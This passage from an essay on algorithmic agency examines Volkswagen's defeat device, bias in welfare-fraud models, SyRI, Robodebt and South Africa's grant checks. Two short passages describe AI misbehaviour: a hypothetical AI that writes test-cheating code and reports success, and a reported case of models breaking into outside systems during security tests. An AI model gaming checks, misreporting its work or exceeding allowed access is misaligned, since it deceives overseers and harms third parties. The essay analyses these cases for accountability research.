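Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write on ethics and computing, used the Volkswagen case to argue that neither the people nor the software alone explains the fraud. The software had causal agency, because it changed how the engine ran, but only the people had intentional agency. They call this combination of user, designer and artefact "triadic agency". The user wants to achieve a goal and hands the task to the designer, who creates an artefact that supplies the causal power needed to achieve it.

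"User" here means whoever commissions the artefact. At Volkswagen, the users were the top managers, not the drivers. The managers wanted a car that would meet both their performance targets and the emissions standards. The engineers were the designers, and the cheating software was the artefact.

Johnson and Verdicchio think a list of contributors is not enough, because the contributors affect one another. The engineers could plan to cheat in this way only because software could recognise a test. So the software helped to shape the intention as well as carry it out. This is the part of Latour's view that the Volkswagen case supports best.

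Although the three parts share the agency, Johnson and Verdicchio assign responsibility only to people. They argue that holding someone responsible is a way to influence how people behave, so responsibility should fall on those who can prevent the harm. Courts have also held individuals responsible. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and sent two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. Disputes about individual liability have continued, and in October 2026 a court in Celle declared invalid a settlement that Volkswagen had reached in 2021 with Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

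These disputes are about who knew what and who decided what. Volkswagen's top managers maintained that the engineers had decided on their own to cheat. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the managers had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report that they couldn't meet those goals. US prosecutors alleged that the head of engine development knew the cars could pass emissions tests only by cheating and let the project continue anyway.

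In the invented benefits office, the head of the office is the commissioning user, the software firm is the designer and the fraud score is the artefact. This triad helps separate the decision to buy a fraud model from the decisions made in building it. But it has no place for the official who sees the score of 82 and suspends the cleaner's payment, because she neither commissioned nor designed the model. Government systems often depend on officials like her, so the triad needs at least one more part to describe those systems fully.

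Johnson and Verdicchio also consider a variant in which Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI that can write software. The managers tell it to get the car through the test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports that it has succeeded. Regulators later discover that its code cheats in much the same way as the real software did, although no person wrote that code or asked for it.

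In their analysis, the AI has taken over the designer's role but still has only causal agency, so it can be neither malicious nor negligent. They look for responsibility first among the managers and then in the earlier triad that produced the AI, where the managers were again the users and human software engineers were the designers. An investigator could ask whether the managers wanted an AI that would solve problems regardless of the law, or whether the engineers ignored an instruction to keep its solutions legal.

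Their choice of an AI as the designer raises a difficulty. They say that human designers who accept a task intend to complete it. They think the AI has no intentions, so it can be a designer only if designing something doesn't require any. They deny it intentions because they think computation and human mental states are different kinds of thing. But they admit that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the opposing theory that a mental state could itself be computational. Under List's definitions, which identify beliefs and desires by what they do, the imagined AI would plausibly be an intentional agent, because it found a means to its goal that nobody had given it.

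The variant is therefore a much better case for the argument from purpose than the real software. It also suggests that we can look for the people responsible without first settling whether the AI had intentions. A company that tells a contractor to get a result by any means may be negligent, even though the contractor is certainly an agent.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the instructions for recognising a test, but people usually specify much less of what a learned model does. The software firm chose a measure of error, such as how often the model's predictions differed from investigators' conclusions about past claims, and training adjusted the model to reduce it. The model gives weight to irregular earnings because doing so improved its predictions on past cases, not because anyone at the firm decided that such earnings were suspicious.

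The formula can also differ from the goal people had in mind. Investigators' conclusions cover only the fraud they looked for and found, so a model might do well on the formula by learning which claimants investigators tended to pursue, even if other claimants cheated just as often.

In *The agency of algorithms*, Peeters cites work by the criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat to suggest that this kind of learning moves discretion from the system's designers to the algorithm. The result does contain something no person chose, but the fraud model doesn't choose between lawful outcomes for the cleaner, as an official with discretion would. It applies a weight that training fixed months earlier. Engineers started the training, which searched through possible patterns and finished before her claim arrived. If searching for a means to a goal is what makes something an agent, the training process is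 a better candidate than the software that produces her score.

Some systems do search for ways to complete a task while they are running. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that some of its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly in security tests and broken into real outside systems. In such cases people supply the task and the system chooses steps that nobody specified. Knowing the goal then helps explain the system's behavior in a way that a fixed list of instructions could not, because it helps predict that the system will try another route when the first one fails. Volkswagen's software had no alternative routes to try, and fraud scores don't either.

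### Bridges, moulding machines and tomatoes

Peeters's first ground includes bias as well as purpose. Here, a system is biased if it systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people. Sometimes a designer intends this. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the best-known example, the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York City.

Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had about two hundred of these bridges built. Some left as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Winner, relying on a biography of Moses by Robert Caro, says that Moses wanted to keep out poor and Black people, who normally used public transport. The bridges limited their access to Jones Beach, a public park Moses had created. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the railway there.

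The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputes this account in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He traces the claim about Moses's motive to two interviews in Caro's book, one of them with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event. He also points out that American parkways generally barred buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Higher bridges would have cost considerably more, and visitors could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads.

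The ban on buses is a strong objection, but it may not fully explain the low clearances. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* cites Thomas Campanella, a Cornell city planning professor, who found that clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway were "substantially lower" than on other parkways. If the ban also applied to those parkways, it can't explain the difference. The difference doesn't prove a racist motive either, since, as Joerges notes, Moses had each bridge fitted individually to its landscape.

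To settle this, historians would need to know what Moses thought and what he told his engineers. Measuring the bridges again would not be enough, because a bigot, an economiser or a lover of landscape could have built the same bridge. The purpose built into a bridge is a fact about the people who built it. The same is true of a suspicious variable in a fraud model, which may be there out of prejudice or because an engineer included every column of the database.

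Winner's other example of deliberate design is similar. In the mid-1880s, the Chicago factory of the farm-machinery maker Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at a cost of about $500,000. They made worse castings than the skilled workers had, and at a higher price. McCormick was fighting the workers' union at the time, and the machines let him replace its members with unskilled labour. He gave the machines up after three years, but by then the union was gone. The goal of breaking the union explains why McCormick bought the machines and put up with bad castings, but not how the machines poured metal.

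Winner thinks a design can be harmful without anyone intending harm. Many American buildings, buses and pavements shut disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had long neglected their needs. He also describes a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though production rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two researchers concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner still considers the harvester political, because agricultural research had long favoured large producers.

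### Where bias comes from

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who study how values enter the design of technology, sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds by origin.

Pre-existing bias, whether conscious or unconscious, comes from institutions, habits and attitudes that predate the system. If investigators have long suspected people with irregular work, any model trained on the investigators' files will reproduce that bias. Pre-existing bias also includes prejudice that a designer deliberately writes into the software.

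Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from the way designers turn a messy situation into something a computer can process. Suppose the benefits software compares each month's income with the month before. A cleaner paid every four weeks gets two payslips in one calendar month each year. The software treats this as a sudden rise in income, even if no one involved had any view about cleaners.

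Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because circumstances have changed. A model trained when few people worked through delivery apps might work acceptably for years, then start flagging thousands of honest couriers as that kind of work becomes more common.

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies this classification to machine learning and argues that looking for prejudice in the data is not enough. One reason is that an existing bias can grow stronger when people's responses to a system's outputs are fed back into it as new data. A small calculation shows how this can happen even if the designer isn't prejudiced.

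### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose an office pays benefits to two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In both groups, 10% of claims contain an error. In the past, officials checked 400 claims from group A and only 100 from group B, perhaps because group A lived closer to the office. The checked claims were typical of their groups, so officials found 40 errors in group A and 10 in group B.

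To train a model on all 2,000 claims, the firm has to label each one "error" or "clean". It labels the unchecked claims "clean" because nobody found anything wrong with them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Claims checked | 400 | 100 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate the model learns | 4% | 1% |
| Errors missed | 60 | 90 |
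| Correct claims checked | 360 of 900 (40%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

The learned rate is the share of claims that officials checked multiplied by the true error rate. For group A this is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and for group B it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The model therefore rates group A as four times as risky, only because officials checked a larger share of its claims. Most of the errors they missed are in group B.

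Now suppose the office can afford 500 checks the next year and divides them in proportion to the learned rates. It again checks 400 claims from group A and 100 from group B, again finds 40 errors and 10, and retrains the model on the results. The new data seem to confirm the old model. More generally, if R is the number of checks in group A for each check in group B, and the true error rates are a and b, then

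R next year = R this year × (a / b)

When the true rates are equal, a / b is 1 and the original imbalance persists. If the error rate in group B doubles to 20%, a / b is one half, so R falls from 4 to 2, then to 1, then to one half. The office doesn't check group B more than group A until the fourth year, although group B's claims were twice as likely to be wrong all along. After that, R keeps halving until officials hardly check group A at all, even though a tenth of that group's claims contain errors.

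The firm could avoid the original mistake by using only the checked claims, which give a rate of 10% for both groups (40/400 and 10/100). This works because the checked claims were typical. If officials had picked the claims that looked most suspicious, the firm would also need some randomly chosen checks. The control group that DWP mixes into its reviews of benefit advances provides this kind of comparison.

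All three kinds of bias appear in the example. The uneven checks existed before the model, labelling unchecked claims as clean was a technical decision, and the loop emerged in use. A supporter of algorithmic agency could say that the software has now done something of its own, since nobody wanted group A to face four times as many checks and the designers might be horrified to find out.

The software has causal agency, since it helps to keep the imbalance going. But the argument from purpose works only if a goal explains the software's behaviour, and the goal of finding errors doesn't explain this imbalance. Because both groups have the same error rate, any division of the 500 checks would find about 50 errors. Checking 250 claims from each group would have served the office's goal just as well and treated the groups equally.

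Thus neither deliberate nor unchosen bias supports the argument. A purpose explains a deliberate bias, but that purpose belongs to a designer or a client. When a bias is unchosen, the software looks more independent because it is harder to find a person who intended the result. But the result then has no purpose that could make the software an agent in the sense the argument requires. Unchosen bias is better evidence for the weaker claim that algorithms make a difference their designers did not plan.

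### Two Dutch profiling systems

Dutch law gave one profiling system its purpose. Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, linked records from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, the tax authority and the immigration service were among the bodies that could request an analysis. The permitted data included people's work, taxes, property, housing and past penalties. If the analysis found an increased risk, the minister for social affairs could send the requesting body a "risk report", meaning that the person was worth investigating. People could ask whether the register contained a report about them, but nobody informed them separately after an investigation.

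Officials also chose where to use the system. Government teams carried out 160 joint anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014, and 22 of these used SyRI or its forerunners. Of the 21 they completed, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods. The minister said these projects were also meant to improve living conditions and offer help to people who avoided care. After SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014, officials launched five more projects, four of them named after neighbourhoods or districts. One project's title included the words "vulnerable neighbourhoods".

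This resembles the uneven checks in the two-group example, except that people made the choice openly and before any computer analysed the data. A project that examines one neighbourhood can find fraud only there. The law also required the participating bodies to report the results of their investigations to the minister within 20 months. If anyone used those results to build later risk models without allowing for where the teams had looked, the models would have reproduced the same pattern.

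Several civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union confederation challenged the law. In February 2020 the court ruled that it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges found that the law did not strike a fair balance between the purpose of fighting fraud and the intrusion into people's lives, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". They declared that the law had no binding effect.

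SyRI's built-in purpose was about as explicit as a purpose can be, but it was set out in a statute, and the court treated it as the state's purpose throughout. The court could judge whether the state had pursued that purpose by acceptable means without asking whether SyRI had any goals.

The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits combined human choices with learned patterns. From 2013, the model, trained on past applications, scored new ones for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with high scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although entitlement required lawful residence, not Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's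 score, and that officials reviewing high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score.

People put nationality into the model, and training determined how much it counted, so the result came from both the designers and the algorithm. Whoever selected the inputs may have wanted only accurate predictions, without intending any bias, but they could have foreseen that a nationality variable might sort people by nationality.

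The model was also only one part of a larger scandal. The tax authority demanded that thousands of parents repay their benefits, often because of small mistakes or missing paperwork, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The model affected which parents were scrutinized, but the size of the debts came mainly from a strict reading of the law. A parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs might have to return the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Separate anti-fraud teams had also stopped payments to whole groups of parents on suspicion. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2025 the state was still compensating families.

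### A model designed to be fair

Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare-fraud model, called Smart Check, without these faults. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined it and published their findings in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics of each welfare application, and the city left out nationality and gender. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations.

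The model didn't use nationality, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. Other characteristics can carry much of the same information as nationality, so a model can treat nationalities differently without receiving that variable. The city's developers then reweighted the cases in the training data, which reduced the gap in their tests.

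In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

The designers tried to make Smart Check fair, but its bias still changed direction when it was used on new applicants. This is good evidence that a designer's purpose does not determine everything a trained model does, but much weaker evidence that the model had a purpose of its own. Smart Check disadvantaged different people in the pilot than in the early tests, which is not what we would expect if it had been trying to disadvantage a particular group.

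## When humans are excluded from the decision

The argument from exclusion starts from the 40 claims a month on which the invented benefits office's software suspends payment before any official opens the file. It works by elimination:

1. Someone or something decided to suspend the payment.
2. No human decided it.
3. So the software decided it, and anything that decides is an agent.

This argument works only if it covers every possible decision-maker. A critic can reply that people decided these cases earlier, when they wrote the rule, or that the office decided them as an organisation. A more radical reply is that the software produced an output and nobody decided anything.

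### A sentence with no choice in it

Suppose a statute requires five years in prison for anyone convicted of carrying a gun in public, with no exceptions. A judge who thinks a defendant deserves one year must still impose five. She didn't choose the length, and nobody else considered what this defendant deserved. We say that the legislature fixed the sentence in advance for everyone who would be convicted of the crime. We don't call the statute an agent, although the same process of elimination would imply that the statute made the decision.

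The same explanation applies to the benefits software. The head of the office decided that claimants who score above 90 lose their payments. She didn't know who they would be, just as legislators don't know who the future defendants under their laws will be.

When a statute fixes the sentence for a crime, only one sentence is lawful once the jury has convicted the defendant. If the court replaced the judge with a machine that read the verdict and printed "five years", the machine would take over a step that involved no choice, and it is hard to see how that could make it an agent. A defender of algorithmic agency can point out that a statute has no effect until a judge applies it, while software applies its own rule. This is a real difference, but it matters less than it seems, because applying a rule need not involve any choice.

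The judge still exercises judgement elsewhere in the case. She may have to rule on whether a starting pistol is a gun, or whether a parked car is a public place. She can also say in open court that the result is absurd. Software that took over her whole job would need answers to such questions in advance. A speed camera needs very few such answers, but benefits software needs a definition of "income" that works for every claimant. Comparing benefits software to a statute makes it look better than it is, because a legislature debates a five-year sentence in public, whereas a definition of income may exist only in a technical document that no legislator has read.

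### Two meanings of "decision"

The claimant's letter comes from the city benefits office, which has the legal power to suspend her payment, so it is natural to say that the office decided. The argument by elimination leaves out the office because it is neither a human nor an algorithm.

Organisations can make decisions that most of their members would reject. Suppose a panel of three awards grants to people who cannot work and have no other support. The first member thinks an applicant meets both conditions, the second thinks she meets only the first, and the third thinks she meets only the second. If the panel votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and she gets the grant, although two members would have refused it. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right.

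Saying that the office decided identifies who is accountable for the outcome but doesn't explain how the outcome came about. It would be equally true if an official had spent a whole morning on the file.

The more radical reply is that deciding means settling a question after considering it. A coin determines which team kicks off, but it doesn't decide. Likewise, the software compared 93 with 90 and stopped a payment, but nobody considered whether this claimant should lose her income, which may be her complaint. But an office could abuse this reply by telling her that there was no decision to appeal.

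That would be a bad excuse, because "decision" can mean either an official act that changes someone's position or making up one's mind. The suspension is clearly a decision in the official sense, whatever test a court might apply. But as the mandatory sentence shows, an official act doesn't require anyone to have made up their mind about the particular case. The argument from exclusion starts with the official sense, which makes its first premise obviously true, then switches to the other sense, in which deciding would be evidence of agency.

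Without that change of meaning, the argument still shows that the software can stop a payment with no further human step. The software therefore has what Dung calls efficacy, and this makes a large practical difference to the claimant.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The reply that the designers decided in advance is weaker when a system uses a learned model. The people who wrote the Dutch speeding rules knew which drivers would get a fine, but neither the head of the benefits office nor the software firm knew which kinds of claimant would score above 90. They decided only to let a model sort the claims and to act on its results.

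Suppose the sentencing statute is changed to say that the sentence will be whatever number a sealed box prints. The legislature has decided to use the box, but it hasn't decided that this defendant will get seven years. Whether the box has decided depends on what is inside. Dice would determine the sentence without deciding anything, while a hidden panel of retired judges who read the file would decide it.

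A fraud score falls between the dice and the panel. Its output depends on the facts of the claim, unlike a roll of the dice. But the model can't assess whether irregular hours are suspicious in this particular case, or take account of the claimant's explanation that she cleans a school that closes for the holidays. A language-model agent that read her letter, asked for her work schedule and wrote a reasoned conclusion would behave much more like the panel. It would be a better candidate for agency because of how it handled reasons, and removing the officials around it would not make it a stronger one.

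Kätliin Lember's *An administrative algorithmic decision is more than a sum of its parts*, published by Nederland Rechtsstaat, gives a legal reason not to fully automate some decisions. Its example is a permit for an activity that must not "adversely affect the environment". No programmer can fully define an adverse effect in advance, so an official has to judge the facts and justify the result with reasons that go beyond describing what the algorithm did. The algorithm can sort information, calculate a value or make a recommendation, but it can't issue the permit alone.

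Lember also divides the process into commissioning, model-building and decision-making. Project managers and developers make choices long before an official sees a case, so a misreading of the law during commissioning can make the final decision unlawful even if the model works as its developers intended.

### How exclusion varies

Exclusion is a matter of degree, since even an automated system needs people to monitor its performance, as Peeters points out in *The agency of algorithms*. Two offices can run the same software, which suspends payments before any human sees the file, and still exclude people to very different extents. In one, an official can correct a mistake by restoring the payment the same afternoon after a phone call. In the other, the claimant has to appeal in writing, and the person who hears the appeal may look only at the data the software used.

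When front-line officials lose discretion, much of it moves to the people who write the rules and design the system, as Bovens and Zouridis found in the Dutch student grants office. The work of establishing the facts can move to the people receiving benefits, as it did in Australia.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their entitlement depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office, however, gave the department annual figures. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the department divided each annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

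Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported zero. Suppose also that the benefit, in simplified form, is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned. She is entitled to the full A$600 when she earns nothing, but would be entitled to only A$100 if she earned A$1,000. Averaging therefore produces an overpayment of A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$6,500 in total, although she owes nothing.

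A man who hid his earnings, by comparison, worked during the 13 fortnights when he was on benefit and earned nothing in the other 13.

| | Woman who reported correctly | Man who hid his earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly earnings while on benefit | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Fortnightly earnings in the other 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Average the department would use | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Total benefit received | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
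| Debt according to averaging | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$7,800 |

The two get identical bills because averaging discards the timing of their earnings, which is the only difference between them. Averaging does little harm when someone earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation by the writer of an expert report on the scheme, notes that the method suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

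The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but only "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Staff could also investigate a mismatch themselves, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records. Robodebt removed much of this checking and left recipients to disprove the debt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) explains that a successful challenge might require payslips from the period in question, and people who no longer had them effectively couldn't contest the debt.

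Staff still answered the telephone, but their powers were limited. An inquiry report reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2022) includes evidence from a witness who asked Centrelink, the department's benefits service, about repeated calls from debt collectors. The witness recalled being told, "The computer is initiating these calls and they can't be overridden". Staff then offered to reduce the amount, so somebody had given them the power to change the size of the debt but apparently not to stop the calls.

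#### What went wrong, and who chose it

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The department collected only part of this, wrongly recovering over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its report, as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The report described the automation as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated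 decision-making review body*.

Those fixed rules make Robodebt a poor example of algorithmic agency. The software divided by 26 because people had programmed it to, and an official with a calculator and the same instructions would have sent the woman the same bill. In one respect the case is even clearer than the mandatory sentence, because the department's formula contradicted the law it was supposed to apply, while a judge who imposes five years is following the statute.

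The department's persistence is also hard to attribute to software. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the findings, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. During those three years, people in the department and the government could have changed the rule.

Automation still mattered, because an official who reviewed the woman's file might have noticed that her job ended just before her benefit began. Staff time would also have limited how many cases the department could pursue. Removing the staff allowed one bad rule to affect hundreds of thousands of people, which is a strong reason to worry about excluding humans even if the software decided nothing.

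Two of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal specifically with automated decision-making. The commission called for a consistent legal framework, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and business rules that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Many other recommendations concern human conduct, such as consulting front-line staff about new programmes and getting legal advice before ministers approve a policy.

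In 2020, the former government reached a settlement with victims that The New Daily valued at A$1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission referred six people for investigation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examines their conduct.

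### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to working-age adults with almost no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications online and uses automated checks to find out whether applicants are poor enough to qualify.

The agency looks for the applicant's name in government databases, including those for unemployment insurance, student aid and tax. It also asks the applicant's bank how much money came into the account that month, and refuses the grant if the total exceeds R624, whatever the money was for. allAfrica's *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The deposits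 look like income, and no official reviews the application to learn where they came from.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that a one-off payment doesn't count. He found the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable, and noted that SASSA had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports. He also found the database check unfair, because the government knew its records were out of date.

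Defining income involves a lot of discretion. The government told the court that excluding gifts and other irregular payments from income could add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant. Twala considered the cost estimates speculative, but even a fraction of that sum would make the definition a major policy choice. A front-line official could once have decided whether funeral money counts by asking the applicant, but in the automated system, whoever defined income decided this for everyone.

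Applicants could appeal to a tribunal of people appointed by the minister, so the system included human judgement. But the regulations prohibited evidence that the applicant hadn't supplied with the original application, and the online form had no place for supporting documents. The tribunal therefore couldn't consider a letter from the funeral director. During the case, the government conceded that this procedure was too narrow. The organisations point out that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That figure is weak evidence of whether the refusals were correct, since a tribunal limited to the original information would tend to repeat the original answer.

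#### What the numbers show

The number of people the automated checks wrongly excluded is less certain. The applicants cited a 2021 report which estimated that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. The estimate was based on how old the unemployment data were and how often people change jobs, not on a count of individual cases.

Approved applications fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new rules took effect, mostly because fewer people applied. Total applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the approval rate was about 69% in both months. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links a drop in successful applicants to the updated digital process, but the new rules also lowered the income limit. Those who didn't apply may have expected a refusal or been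 unable to use the online form, so exclusion can begin before an algorithm has any data to process.

Twala treated the checks as the government's choice throughout. He concluded that the state persisted with the bank check to reduce the number of beneficiaries and save money. The National Treasury denied that purpose and said the checks kept out people who didn't qualify.

Twala also objected that the regulations gave officials "unfettered discretion", because they didn't explain what to do when the bank check and the databases disagreed. His judgment doesn't simply favour officials over machines, since officials with no rules to follow can be as arbitrary as an automated rule applied without human review.

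#### The appeal

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports that counsel for the agency defended automation as the only practical way to handle about 15 million people on the system. He said human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected.

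By a rough calculation, if officials spent five minutes a month on each of 15 million people, the work would take 1.25 million hours a month and need more than 8,000 full-time staff. Checking only the roughly 6.5 million who aren't receiving the grant would still need about 3,600. The objection is therefore serious if the alternative is for an official to read every file. The High Court instead told the agency to accept applications at its offices and to allow new evidence on appeal, and it left in place the regulation that lets the agency use a signed declaration and a questionnaire. Relying on the declaration and questionnaire would need fewer staff but make false claims easier.

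The appeal court had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant. The department had postponed a planned replacement because the replacement's design depends on the same rules.

### Records that nobody checks

In Australia and South Africa, one can at least name the agency responsible. This is harder when one organisation keeps the records and others act on them, as with the Dutch civil registry, which Peeters and Arjan Widlak examined in a 2018 study. Municipalities record where people live, and other public bodies use the data to decide what those people may receive or must pay.

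In *The agency of algorithms*, Peeters distinguishes chains of organisations from networks. The police and the public prosecutor form a chain because they handle a case in a set order under a shared legal framework. Organisations in a network have no set order or common definitions, and nobody tells the record-keeper what happened as a result of its data. A municipality may therefore change an address without knowing which benefits depend on it.

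Suppose a man sleeps at his mother's flat twice a week and registers there to receive his post. The municipality records only an address. The housing benefit agency's software treats this entry as evidence that he shares the household, adds his wages to his mother's income and cuts her benefit. A municipal clerk handled the registration but had no say over the benefit. The benefit agency applied its rules correctly, but to information that nobody there had checked.

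Peeters and Widlak found that the bodies using registry data tended to rely on it completely and had no incentive to add a human check, although they remained responsible for their own decisions about citizens. Municipalities felt pressure to act as enforcers because other bodies had a financial interest in accurate records. There were also signs that technical convenience sometimes took precedence over fair procedure. In a later study of how errors spread between organisations, Widlak and Peeters again found that users accepted the data without looking at the citizen's actual situation.

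A case study like this can show how an error passes from one system to another, but not how often this happens. The mother's case still poses a problem for every account of who decided. The designers of each system made sensible choices separately. It is correct to say "the institution decided" if this means that the institution must answer for the cut, but nobody in the housing benefit agency ever considered whether her son lived with her. The argument from exclusion has trouble too. No single algorithm produced the result, so its supporters would have to treat the whole network of registers and programs as the agent, although it has no common goal and no part of it detects the outcome. It is most accurate to say that several people and programs each settled a small question without anyone deciding whether the mother should lose her money.

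### Albania's AI "minister"

Excluding humans from a decision is usually a way to save time and money, but in Albania excluding them was itself the stated aim. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Rama said that decisions on public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make the tenders completely free of corruption.

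At the time, Diella was a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal, where it had helped people find services and obtain official documents since January 2025. Its role in awarding contracts was still a plan. The government did not explain what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent people from manipulating the system. Diella also did not have a minister's legal powers, since the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

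If Diella did judge tenders, it would be a more interesting case than Robodebt, because comparing bids for a hospital means weighing price against quality and the bidder's experience, and no formula settles in advance how to do that. A system that read the bids and gave reasons for its choice would be more like the panel of judges in the sealed box than the dice.

Using an algorithm to evaluate bids still wouldn't remove people from procurement. Someone has to decide that a hospital needs a scanner, write the specification and set the weight given to price. An official who wants a particular firm to win can require a feature that only that firm offers, and even an impartial evaluator would then choose that firm. Someone also has to check that the firm delivers what it promised.

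The people who build the system also have interests. Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed Diella with Microsoft. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director placed under house arrest over the alleged rigging of tenders.

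## How an algorithm steers officials who may overrule it

In the invented benefits office, an official reviews each of the 360 claims a month that score from 70 to 90, and she is free to pay them even though the software recommends suspension. The argument from exclusion therefore doesn't cover these claims, but the argument from steering does. According to that argument, the recommendation still changes what she decides, and not only by giving her good reasons, so the software acts on her, and something that acts on people is an agent.

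The condition about good reasons keeps the argument from applying to simple instruments as well. A thermometer that reads 39 degrees changes what a doctor does, but only because the reading is true and relevant. The doctor uses the thermometer, and it would be odd to say that the thermometer acts on her. Supporters of the argument therefore need cases in which an algorithm's recommendation changes an official's decision for some reason other than being true and relevant.

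### When an official is right to follow the score

Suppose six in ten flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent, and the office's policy is to suspend payment when fraud is more likely than not. An official who knows this and has no other evidence about a flagged claim has a good reason to suspend payment.

The cleaner whose claim scored 82 then sends a letter from her employer confirming her irregular hours. Suppose honest claimants can produce such a letter nine times as often as dishonest ones. The odds of fraud were 3 to 2, and the letter divides them by nine:

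(3/2) × (1/9) = 1/6

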